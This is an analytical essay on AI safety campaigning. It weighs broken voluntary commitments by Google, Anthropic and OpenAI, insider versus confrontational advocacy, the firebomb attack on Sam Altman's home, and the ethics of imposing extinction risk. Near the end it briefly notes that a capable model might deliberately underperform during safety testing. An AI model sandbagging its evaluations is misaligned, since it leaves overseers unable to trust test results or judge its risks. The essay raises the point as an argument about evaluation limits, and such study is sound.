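The case that Google's 22-day delay breached paragraph VII is weak, because the text sets no deadline. Google's defenders make this point about all its reporting promises, and some add that a launch-day deadline would push safety staff to rush their tests. Critics reply that anyone who hears a company promise to report on its models will expect the report in time to be useful. They have a point about what Google led people to expect, but that doesn't show Google broke the terms of the paragraph.

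Paragraph VIII is the strongest part of the case, and PauseAI calls this breach explicit. The words "if at all" mean that Google could have complied by announcing that no government had tested the model, but it didn't do so even when reporters asked directly. Google might answer that the paragraph requires only a general account of how outsiders take part, not a list for every model, and that an earlier report had described its external testing programme. But a general account would have left people guessing about the model in dispute. On the natural reading, Google was in breach from March until August 2025, when it gave TIME the information it should have made public. That is a real failure, but a much smaller one than PauseAI alleges when it says Google "effectively ignored" its commitments.

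Other companies did no better by the same standard. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google had taken. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and by late August xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had singled out Google because Google was close by. That makes sense for people lobbying British MPs, but anyone who followed only this campaign would get a poor idea of which company was worst.

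Google's spokespeople accepted none of the three demands in their replies to TIME and Fortune, but the company's practice did change. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google said it had given the UK institute early access, and it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. This met part of the third demand without anyone having to ask. It is unknown whether the letter contributed to the change, which Google may already have been planning.

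### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's computers

Anthropic's case is different because the company withdrew its promise openly. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause development of more powerful models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Such clauses were not unusual. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge, citing changes in politics and competition.

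Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments. In paragraph IV it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, so a critic might say that it broke a second promise by withdrawing the first. But the opening of the Seoul text allows the companies' "approaches", which it describes as those set out in paragraphs I to VIII, to evolve as long as the companies publicly explain why. Read literally, this allows a company to revise even its promise to stop if it gives its reasons, and Anthropic did give reasons. The people who relied on the old pledge still lost something, because the pledge was valuable only if it bound the company when circumstances became inconvenient.

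In 2023 OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how humans could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Within a year the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research, and Sam Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do on safety.

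Even this promise was hard to check because of its wording. OpenAI had until 2027 to provide the 20% and never said how much it would provide each year, so nobody could prove in 2024 that it had missed the target. Outsiders also cannot see how a company allocates its computing power, so they can easily check a precise figure only if the company publishes that information.

### Scoring the promises

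Watchdogs such as the Midas Project collect apparent breaches one at a time. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a more systematic approach. It scores the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit to describe how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that adopted every leading practice already found in its peers' frameworks would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%.

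These scores measure what the companies have written, not whether they have done it. A company could score well for a strong framework and then ignore it, while another that promised little and kept its word would score badly. Outsiders also struggle to score compliance because, as the assessment found, many of the commitments are so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

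That vagueness seriously weakens the second position, which depends on accusations that anyone can check. It took several pages of close reading to find one fairly clear breach in the Gemini case, and Google disputes it.

### Whether scrutiny teaches companies to promise less

Critics of this approach worry that if campaigners punish broken promises, lawyers will advise companies to make vaguer ones, since a company that promises nothing specific cannot break its word. Campaigners staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's offices even though the company had a comparatively good reputation for safety. A rival might conclude that it is safer not to build such a reputation.

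Some of the evidence fits this worry. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In the text they signed in Seoul the next month, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI and Google both reduced the set of models their promises covered, OpenAI by claiming that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and Google by using the word "experimental". Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause.

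None of this shows that scrutiny was the cause. The Seoul text was vaguer about outside testing, but it added risk thresholds and brought in many more companies, some of which had probably never made such promises. Competition and politics explain the later retreats at least as well. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be faster and first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. The new administration in Washington had promised lighter regulation. Anthropic blamed changes of this sort, not its critics. A company under those pressures might well have loosened its promises without any scrutiny, and perhaps sooner.

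Google's case suggests the opposite, since the company disclosed more as the questions continued. It released no card at first, then a short one, then a longer one, and finally the names of its testers. Google might have published the same things later without being questioned, but the sequence is harder to reconcile with the idea that criticism makes companies disclose less.

Campaigners can also reduce the bad incentive by criticising vague promises as well as broken ones. A company gains less from being vague if an outside assessment gives it a low mark for an empty framework. The same assessment shows that better promises are possible, because each practice behind the 54% figure has already been adopted by at least one company. It would also help if critics treated a company that openly revises a pledge and explains why less harshly than one that quietly ignores it, because otherwise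 companies have no reason to be open about the change.

Joseph Miller argues more bluntly that losing such promises would be no great loss. "Voluntary commitments are just not working," he told TIME, and he wants regulation instead. Bankston likewise concluded that if companies kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements and enforce them. On this view, a broken promise is most useful as evidence that promises are not enough. PauseAI lists the passage of future regulation among its reasons for holding Google accountable.

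But legislation may be delayed or never pass. In 2024 Peter Kyle, later the British technology secretary, said he would "require" the leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI. If scrutiny led companies to withdraw their promises during such a delay, the public could have neither promises nor rules. Some laws also use the companies' own frameworks, so a company that weakens its framework could weaken the law too.

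This approach is also limited even when it works. Google could keep every promise that PauseAI accused it of breaking, by publishing every safety report on launch day and naming every tester, and still go on to build a superintelligence. PauseAI's British branch went further when it marched through London with Pull the Plug in February 2026, calling on the chief executives to publicly support a pause in frontier development, according to PauseAI (2026). That would be a new promise, and any executive who made it could later revise it, as Anthropic did with its own.

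## The case against making enemies of the industry

For most of its history, the AI safety movement rarely accused the companies. Its members took jobs in the companies, governments and think tanks and argued for caution from there, which Transformer calls the "inside game". Those who still favour this approach think that a campaign against the industry is based on a misunderstanding of the problem and alienates the people best placed to help, and they fear that it could get somebody hurt.

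In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated how odd this arrangement looks by asking readers to imagine oil companies and environmental campaigners as two halves of one friendly community that went to the same parties. He then gave reasons for staying on good terms. One was that a campaign might slow the more careful companies and let someone worse take the lead. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build a superintelligence, Facebook build one a few years later, or China build one a few years after that.

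Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, and Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, have a related worry about mass movements. Leicht expects simplistic messages to take over such a movement and lead it to unworkable policies. He also warns that careful organisations would suffer by association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Nguyen thinks safety advocates and broader anti-AI groups can't agree on the facts about, for example, how much water data centres use. Neither man objects specifically to villain framing, but stories with villains are among the simplest a movement can tell. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replies that many technical experts underestimate what the public can understand.

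### The race as the cause

AI companies say that a company that stops alone gives its rivals the lead. If they are right, a conscientious executive may stay in the race because she can at least make her own systems safer, while an unscrupulous one would stay for the money. Their conduct therefore reveals little about their motives, and replacing the person in charge would change little. On this view, campaigners should try to change the incentives through a law or treaty that binds everyone.

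There is some evidence that the companies are caught in a race. Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* describes Dario Amodei as the most safety-focused of the major AI leaders, yet Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Roon, an anonymous poster whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, complained that the companies' rivalry was "burning huge amounts of the commons on public trust in ai". All the companies lose from that, which would be surprising if they were conspiring effectively.

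Anthropic's delay of its flagship model and OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face intrusion show that executives have some freedom to slow down. But both lasted only weeks, and nobody has tested whether a company could survive a year-long pause.

The race is a much weaker excuse for what people in the industry do in politics. Leading the Future, a network of American political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who back a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't. Transformer lists OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its backers. Someone who says his company cannot stop alone ought to welcome a rule that stops everybody. If he pays to defeat politicians who want such rules, the race did not force him to. A backer could answer that he objects only to badly written rules, or to those that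 would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. That may be a good answer in some cases, but he would have to defend it for each rule he opposes.

### What insiders control

Only people inside an AI company can run safety experiments on a model it keeps to itself and decide how much computing power those experiments get. Transformer credits safety researchers at the companies with winning significant computing power for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It also describes a culture in which researchers are quick to criticise any company whose safeguards look weak.

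Much of what the public knows about the companies' failings also comes from insiders. Fortune relied on unnamed sources for its report on OpenAI's superalignment team, and Jacob Coxon's warning carried weight because he had worked at Anthropic. If accusations alienate insiders, a campaign could lose its best informants.

In government, too, quiet persuasion worked for a while. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules for AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute hired leading technical staff from the companies to evaluate models, and other countries set up similar bodies. Advocates inside European institutions helped get transparency and red-teaming requirements into the EU's AI Act. But President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has delayed parts of its act. Gains that depend on a few well-placed people are easy to reverse once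 other people take charge.

Critics of trying to change AI companies from within also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company points to its safety researchers while it builds more powerful models as fast as ever. OpenAI's short-lived superalignment team is a discouraging example, because its researchers had influence only as long as their employer wanted them to.

A movement may be able to use both insiders and accusers. Its more confrontational groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. Rogers says that confrontation can draw attention to an issue and help everyone working on it, but that violence can taint the whole movement. Her example of a helpful flank is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change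 Lab credits it with raising the profile of home insulation, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. But AI campaigners may need cooperation from the people they accuse, which Insulate Britain didn't need from the drivers it held up.

Transformer suggests British abolitionism as another precedent, because its leaders lobbied Parliament while building popular support. But they took two decades to end the slave trade, and people who expect AGI soon don't think they have that long.

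### The devil shift

People in a bitter dispute tend to think their opponents more wicked and more powerful than they are. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin named this tendency in *The Devil Shift* (1987), a study of environmental and land-use disputes around Lake Tahoe. They asked participants to judge the motives, conduct and influence of the other groups, then compared opponents' judgments of a group with those of the wider policy community. The answers broadly fitted their prediction that people would impugn their opponents' motives, judge their behaviour more harshly than others did and overestimate their influence.

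An AI campaigner who makes this mistake could miss a real opportunity. When Amodei and Sam Altman said in September 2026 that development should slow down, a campaigner who took it for public relations would have had no reason to ask them for details. Geoffrey Miller may be making the same mistake when he dismisses the companies' safety research as public relations. A campaigner who trusts every conciliatory statement makes the opposite mistake and will be easy to placate.

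The companies can misjudge their critics too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in April 2026 that "doomers" have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*). That description seems wrong for people who campaign to keep humanity alive. In the same interview, Lehane also criticised people at the opposite extreme, who promise that AI will let everyone live by the beach and paint watercolours.

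The Lake Tahoe study does not establish that AI campaigners are wrong about the companies. It measured exaggeration against the opinions of other people in the dispute, who can be mistaken. If a whole town underestimated a polluter, the one critic who judged it accurately would seem to exaggerate. Some of the power that campaigners attribute to AI companies is also plainly real, such as the $100 million of political spending that some candidates have to run against. The study is a good reason to check an accusation against what a company has done before guessing at its motives.

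### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to WIRED, an internal message said a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The man did not immediately respond to the magazine. A member of OpenAI's security team later told staff there was no indication of an active threat.

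Stop AI identified the man as its co-founder Sam Kirchner. The group alleged that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence and had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds. It said it had expelled him and warned the police and the companies, though it knew of no specific threat. "We wish no harm on anyone, including the people developing artificial superintelligence," it wrote. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman.

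PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically" and stressed that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Its volunteers must sign a commitment to nonviolence, and its organisers reject protest signs with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. But it repeated its accusation that the companies were "putting the entire world at risk".

The more serious case came five months later, on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and set fire to an exterior gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and had threatened to burn down the headquarters. They also say he carried a document that advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors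 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

The state charges include attempted murder and attempted arson, and carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges concern an unregistered firearm, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and the destruction of property with explosives, with a maximum of 20. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). She has also accused prosecutors of inflating "a vandalism case" to please a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called the incident a "targeted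 attack".

In June, police were investigating whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which offers treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said that she was not pursuing diversion for now and that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

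People often mention two shootings alongside this case. Someone fired a gun near Altman's home two days after the firebombing, but Nolan reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target. Police later released the people they first arrested. In Indiana, a city councilman who had supported a data centre said someone fired 13 bullets into his house and left a sign reading "no data centers". He wasn't an AI executive, and the sign concerned a local building project, not extinction.

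### The dispute over blame

Jenkins said the attack on Altman should make the country reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lehane said some of the talk was not responsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of the protest groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. She cited the November 2025 lockdown as a warning sign.

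Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker, published earlier that week, might have contributed to the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but also called fear and anxiety about AI "justified", as quoted in Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. Prosecutors' published account of the document mentions AI and its executives but not a magazine profile.

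The groups replied with what they knew of the suspect. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they thought ambiguous, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting after he received a firm yes.

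PauseAI also argued that groups like itself make violence less likely. Frightened people look for something to do, it said, and without a peaceful movement some of them would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agrees. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the groups' mere existence. This argument and Weiss-Blatt's are both plausible, and both could be true, since a group could calm most of its members and still alarm a few visitors to its forum.

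The strongest reply to Lehane is that AI executives have issued the same warnings. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He later described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us" and signed a letter on the risk of extinction. If such statements are dangerous when a protester makes them, it is hard to see why they are safe when the head of an AI company does, since he has a far larger audience and presumably knows more.

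This reply works against people who blame talk of extinction, but less well against those who object to naming culprits. Altman warned about a technology without telling his listeners that a particular man was knowingly trying to kill their children. Villain framing gives someone who believes in the danger a person to attack and a reason to think that person deserves it.

Campaigners can answer that everybody already knows who runs OpenAI. Altman is the most visible person in the industry, and Nolan suggests that he may be suffering for it. This answer is weaker for less famous people. A campaign that names a mid-level researcher makes a target of someone whose name hardly anyone would otherwise have known.

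### Accusation, dehumanisation and incitement

Much of the dispute over rhetoric confuses three kinds of speech. An accusation alleges that someone did something wrong, and the person can answer it. Dehumanisation denies that someone is fully human, for instance by calling him vermin. Incitement urges others to break the law or hurt someone. In the United States, the government can punish incitement only when the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, a test the Supreme Court set in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969).

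PauseAI US accuses the companies of endangering the world. Miller harshly accuses AI researchers of doing evil, but he rules out violence. The document prosecutors describe called for killings, which no campaign group in this debate has done. A district attorney who condemns "incendiary rhetoric" without saying whether she means accusations or calls for killing could be criticising any of these people.

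The evidence doesn't support the idea that campaigners can make accusations safely as long as they avoid dehumanising anyone. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), Rai, Valdesolo and Graham described strangers to participants in either humanising or dehumanising language. The dehumanising language made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but not more willing to harm someone for behaving immorally. A person who wants to punish a wrongdoer has to see them as a human being who knew better, and a successful accusation presents its target that way. This is a serious argument for not naming individuals at all.

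Nathan Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014) tested milder language by showing people political messages with either neutral wording or common metaphors of violence, such as a promise to "fight" for something. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities but had little effect on everyone else. This fits the worry about a few susceptible listeners better than the idea that harsh words inflame a whole public.

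Both studies are only indirect evidence, since neither tested an accusation that someone is endangering all of humanity. Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from committing it.

A single attack can't show how rhetoric affects violence. People hear about the one man who allegedly threw a firebomb, but not about the many who read the same messages and did nothing, or about anyone whom a peaceful group talked out of violence. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare rates of violence among similar people who had and hadn't encountered the rhetoric, and attacks on AI executives are far too rare for that. In this case they would also have to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effects of the alleged psychosis, the news and the executives' own predictions.

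The rarity of attacks also doesn't prove that accusations are harmless. Suppose a message pushed one listener in ten million towards violence. No survey could detect an effect that small, but a campaign that reached 50 million people would produce five attackers. Campaigners can take precautions against such a risk without knowing its size. They can protest at company offices rather than homes, criticise executives for particular decisions, and leave junior staff unnamed. PauseAI US's vetting of signs is a similar precaution that takes little effort.

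### Whether talk of catastrophe helps the companies

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, objects to campaigns about extinction for a different reason. Its head of journalism argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) that such talk protects the companies. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies, he says, instead draw attention to a hypothetical future disaster, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built. He wants campaigners to accuse the industry of what it is doing now rather than treat it more gently.

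Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed the risks of AI but did not list the collapse of society among them. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter about extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the letter's words and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

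The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the executives planned it. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was useful than that they secretly agreed on it. Some may simply have believed it. The effect on regulation is also mixed, because people worried about catastrophe helped get transparency and red-teaming requirements into the AI Act. The companies don't all tell the same story, either. According to Axios, Google's Sundar Pichai avoids sweeping predictions and presents AI as a gradual extension of familiar products.

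Lehane's complaint about doomers is further evidence against the theory, at least for 2026. OpenAI's policy chief would be unlikely to ask people to tone down talk of extinction if it still helped the company. Such talk may have helped OpenAI in 2023, when legislators were deciding what to regulate, and begun to hurt it once voters turned against AI. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

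Kayser-Bril's objection poses the biggest problem for campaigns that treat executives' predictions as confessions, as Irreplaceable does. If he is right, quoting those predictions helps the industry promote the idea that its products are immensely powerful. A complaint about a missing safety report or the intrusion at Hugging Face avoids this problem because it concerns something a company has already done.

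## Whether anyone is wronged before harm occurs

In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize* those who build AGI, Geoffrey Miller accuses the AI industry of "recklessly imposing extinction risks on all of our kids". If he is right, the wrong is already happening, and someone is guilty of it even if no child ever dies. Philosophers have argued about wrongs of this kind for decades, mostly using guns, cars and toxic chemicals as examples. They largely agree that it can be wrong to endanger someone who comes to no harm, but they disagree about whether doing so wrongs that person.

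### Russian roulette on a sleeping man

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. Smith (2024) uses this case in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* to isolate "pure" risk, which causes neither injury nor fear.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) discusses almost the same case and concludes that the gunman acts wrongly without infringing any claim of the sleeper's. She thinks people have a claim not to suffer harm, but she finds no harm here. She is reluctant to add a claim against risk because it would absurdly cover people at very remote risk. For example, a man who carelessly throws a log onto a highway slightly endangers even someone in Hong Kong who could conceivably fly back that day and trip over it. Thomson thinks the roulette is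 wrong simply because the gunman imposed a high risk of death for no good reason. On her account, an AI executive could be a wrongdoer without having any victims, even among the people he endangers.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the right not to be exposed to risk, which Thomson rejects. He argues that her worry disappears once we stop treating rights as absolute. A man may take some of his absent neighbour's medicine to save his own life, though it still belongs to her and he must make it up to her later. Similarly, a driver infringes a pedestrian's right by exposing her to a tiny risk, but a very small good is enough to justify doing so. The good required rises with the risk, and for the worst risks no amount is normally enough.

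One of McCarthy's arguments matters especially for technologies that endanger everybody. A man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, giving each of a million people a 1-in-a-million chance. If people had a right only against high risks, dumping it in the river might infringe nobody's rights. Yet Smith calculates that a million independent risks of that size give a 64% chance that at least one person comes to harm. McCarthy prefers to say that the polluter slightly infringes the rights of a million people, and that together these infringements make a strong objection to the dumping.

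Smith doubts that this works for ordinary life. Making toast carries a remote risk of burning down the house next door, and it seems odd that a craving for toast could outweigh anyone's rights. McCarthy distinguishes Russian roulette from ordinary risks by the gunman's intentions. Smith responds with the example of a man with a broken toaster who plays a very low-risk form of Russian roulette on someone because a third party has offered him a slice of toast to do it. The man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but his conduct is hardly better for that. AI executives presumably don't want the danger either, and if Smith is right, that doesn't excuse them by itself. But his example relies on the reward being trivial, and AI could bring much larger benefits, such as a cure for cancer.

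Other writers look for an injury in the risk itself. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposure to risk makes a person worse off even if nothing comes of it. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, questions this. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that the injury is a loss of autonomy, as when someone lays traps where others might walk and so leaves them fewer safe options. A reviewer at the legal scholarship review site Jotwell finds this step inadequately argued. The trap comparison is also hard to apply to extinction, because nobody can avoid a rogue superintelligence by walking around it. That could mean that the risk takes away every safe option, or that it leaves people's choices unchanged.

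### Reckless drivers and moral luck

Criminal law can punish dangerous conduct even if no one is hurt. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have borrowed from, makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime. Civil courts are less concerned with risks that harm no one. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (Handfield and Pisciotta 2005) starts from a simple picture in which negligence law repairs losses, so someone who escapes unhurt has no loss to repair.

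Harm still makes a large difference to how people judge an act. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both cars fail to stop, but only one hits a child. Most of us blame that driver more, though the two were equally careless. In *Moral luck*, Nagel (1976) gave that name to cases in which we judge people for something that depended on factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives another example, of a murderer and a would-be murderer whose intended victim happened to trip. Prison sentences in Britain also depend on harm, with a maximum of two years for dangerous driving and life for causing death by dangerous driving.

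Philosophers who accept moral luck, as Hartman does in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, think an unlucky driver can be more blameworthy than an equally careless driver who harms nobody. On that view, campaigners can accuse an AI executive only of the lesser offence for now. If they are wrong, an executive who risks everyone's lives is as guilty today as he would be if everyone died. McCarthy takes a position in between. He thinks whether an act is permissible depends on what one could expect from it at the time, while actual harm bears on compensation and punishment. This seems sensible, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate or to carry out the punishment, so anyone who wants to hold people responsible for it has to do so beforehand.

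The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström (2025) writes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The report is dated 1946, after the test, which went ahead without that further work. Hardly anyone now describes the physicists as having wronged the whole world. They may have had moral luck, or the risk they knowingly took may have been small enough to excuse.

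### A 5% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a developer believes that releasing her new system has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that if things go well, the system will produce medicines that save 1 billion people from an early death. These figures are invented, but the 5% is modest by the industry's standards. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25%.

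Someone who judges by expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability:

- Expected deaths: 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million
- Expected lives saved: 0.95 × 1 billion = 950 million

The release saves a net 550 million lives, so it is better than never building the system. But the developer may have other choices. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 1%, though 200 million of the people she could have saved would die in the meantime. Waiting then saves 792 million lives in expectation and loses 80 million, a net gain of 712 million, so by her own arithmetic she ought to wait.

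The sum also leaves out future generations. Häggström cites an estimate of 10¹⁶ potential future people, and a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 500 trillion lives. That far outweighs the benefit of the medicines, unless AI would also protect humanity from other disasters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson hopes it would, so he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continuing to develop AI. The developer's 5% is above his limit. Häggström adds that such a limit is dangerous if companies apply it to each release separately. At a 2% risk per release, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases, or after 14 at 5%.

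Someone who believes in rights would start with the burden on each person. In one of McCarthy's examples, a Sunday drive gives a man living by the road a 1-in-a-million chance of dying. A 5% chance of death is 50,000 times that risk. By McCarthy's measure, it is as bad as being certain to suffer a harm one-twentieth as serious as death. He says the benefit must "sufficiently" outweigh the burden, but not by how much. One of Thomson's cases suggests a demanding standard. A surgeon may not kill a healthy young man to save five patients who need his organs, even though the developer expects to save fewer than half as many people for each life lost.

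The comparison is a little unfair to her, because the surgeon chooses one man to die, whereas she exposes everybody to the same gamble. The average person in the example has a 12% chance of being saved and a 5% chance of dying in the catastrophe. A believer in rights might therefore be more lenient with her than with the surgeon, but would still need a very good reason why she could not wait.

On a consent-based view, the developer has done wrong even if her calculations are right, because she didn't ask the people she put at risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developer, the driver asks his passengers first. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems "without our permission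 or consent".

Requiring each individual's consent is too strict a test for a whole society, however, because one objector could stop any large project. Häggström prefers collective consent, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such a vote could make even the 5% gamble permissible, though it is unclear how an American election could authorise a risk to people in India. McCarthy allows people to impose a risk without asking when asking would be too onerous, but only if the good already justifies the risk. The developer can't ask 8 billion people individually, but she could ask legislatures.

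### Four defences

A developer may argue in her defence that others would build it anyway. If that is true, she adds less to the danger. For example, if her rivals would create a 5% risk without her, and her entry raises it to 5.5%, she is responsible for an extra 40 million expected deaths, not 400 million. But each rival can say the same about the others, so accepting the defence would excuse all of them for a risk they create together. Häggström thinks the belief helps to explain why executives carry on but doesn't automatically excuse them, and he compares their conduct to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. The defence is strongest for someone who really has no way of stopping the others, and it fails for an executive who won't even promise to stop if the others do.

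**A careful developer is better than a careless one.** If a careful company with a 5% risk replaces a careless one with a 10% risk, it saves 400 million lives in expectation. This may be the companies' best defence, but it works only if the careful company replaces the careless one. If both build their systems, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 14.5%. The industry's history is not encouraging. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI, and all four companies are still competing.

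If the benefits are large, perhaps the public ought to agree to the gamble, but that doesn't mean it has. The average person in the example gains, but the benefits aren't shared equally. A healthy ten-year-old faces the same 5% risk as a dying man and may not need the new medicines for decades, by which time slower and safer research might have found them. Investors also get a share of the profits that most people don't. And people are entitled to turn down even a favourable bet with their own lives.

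A developer who sincerely thinks her work will save lives isn't malicious, and an accuser who calls her a would-be murderer is wrong, but she may still be reckless. The taxi driver may be sure that he can clear the bridge, and his passengers can still object that he has no business being so sure. Sincerity helps most when good evidence supports the belief. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before release, and that their present tests cannot show this. For example, a capable model might deliberately underperform during testing.

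### What a warning does to guilt

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement, reproduced in ControlAI's *Extinction from AI*, that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority". Signing can make an executive's position worse because it shows that he knew of the risk. A driver who doesn't know his brakes are faulty is at most negligent, but if he drives after a mechanic has told him, he is reckless, which the law and most people treat as worse.

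Publicly warning of a danger can also count in an executive's favor. People can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard of, and voters can't consent to it or forbid it. The warning gives them some chance to act, and it would be perverse to treat the executive who gave it worse than a rival who privately believed the same thing and kept quiet.

I think both effects are real because they answer different charges.

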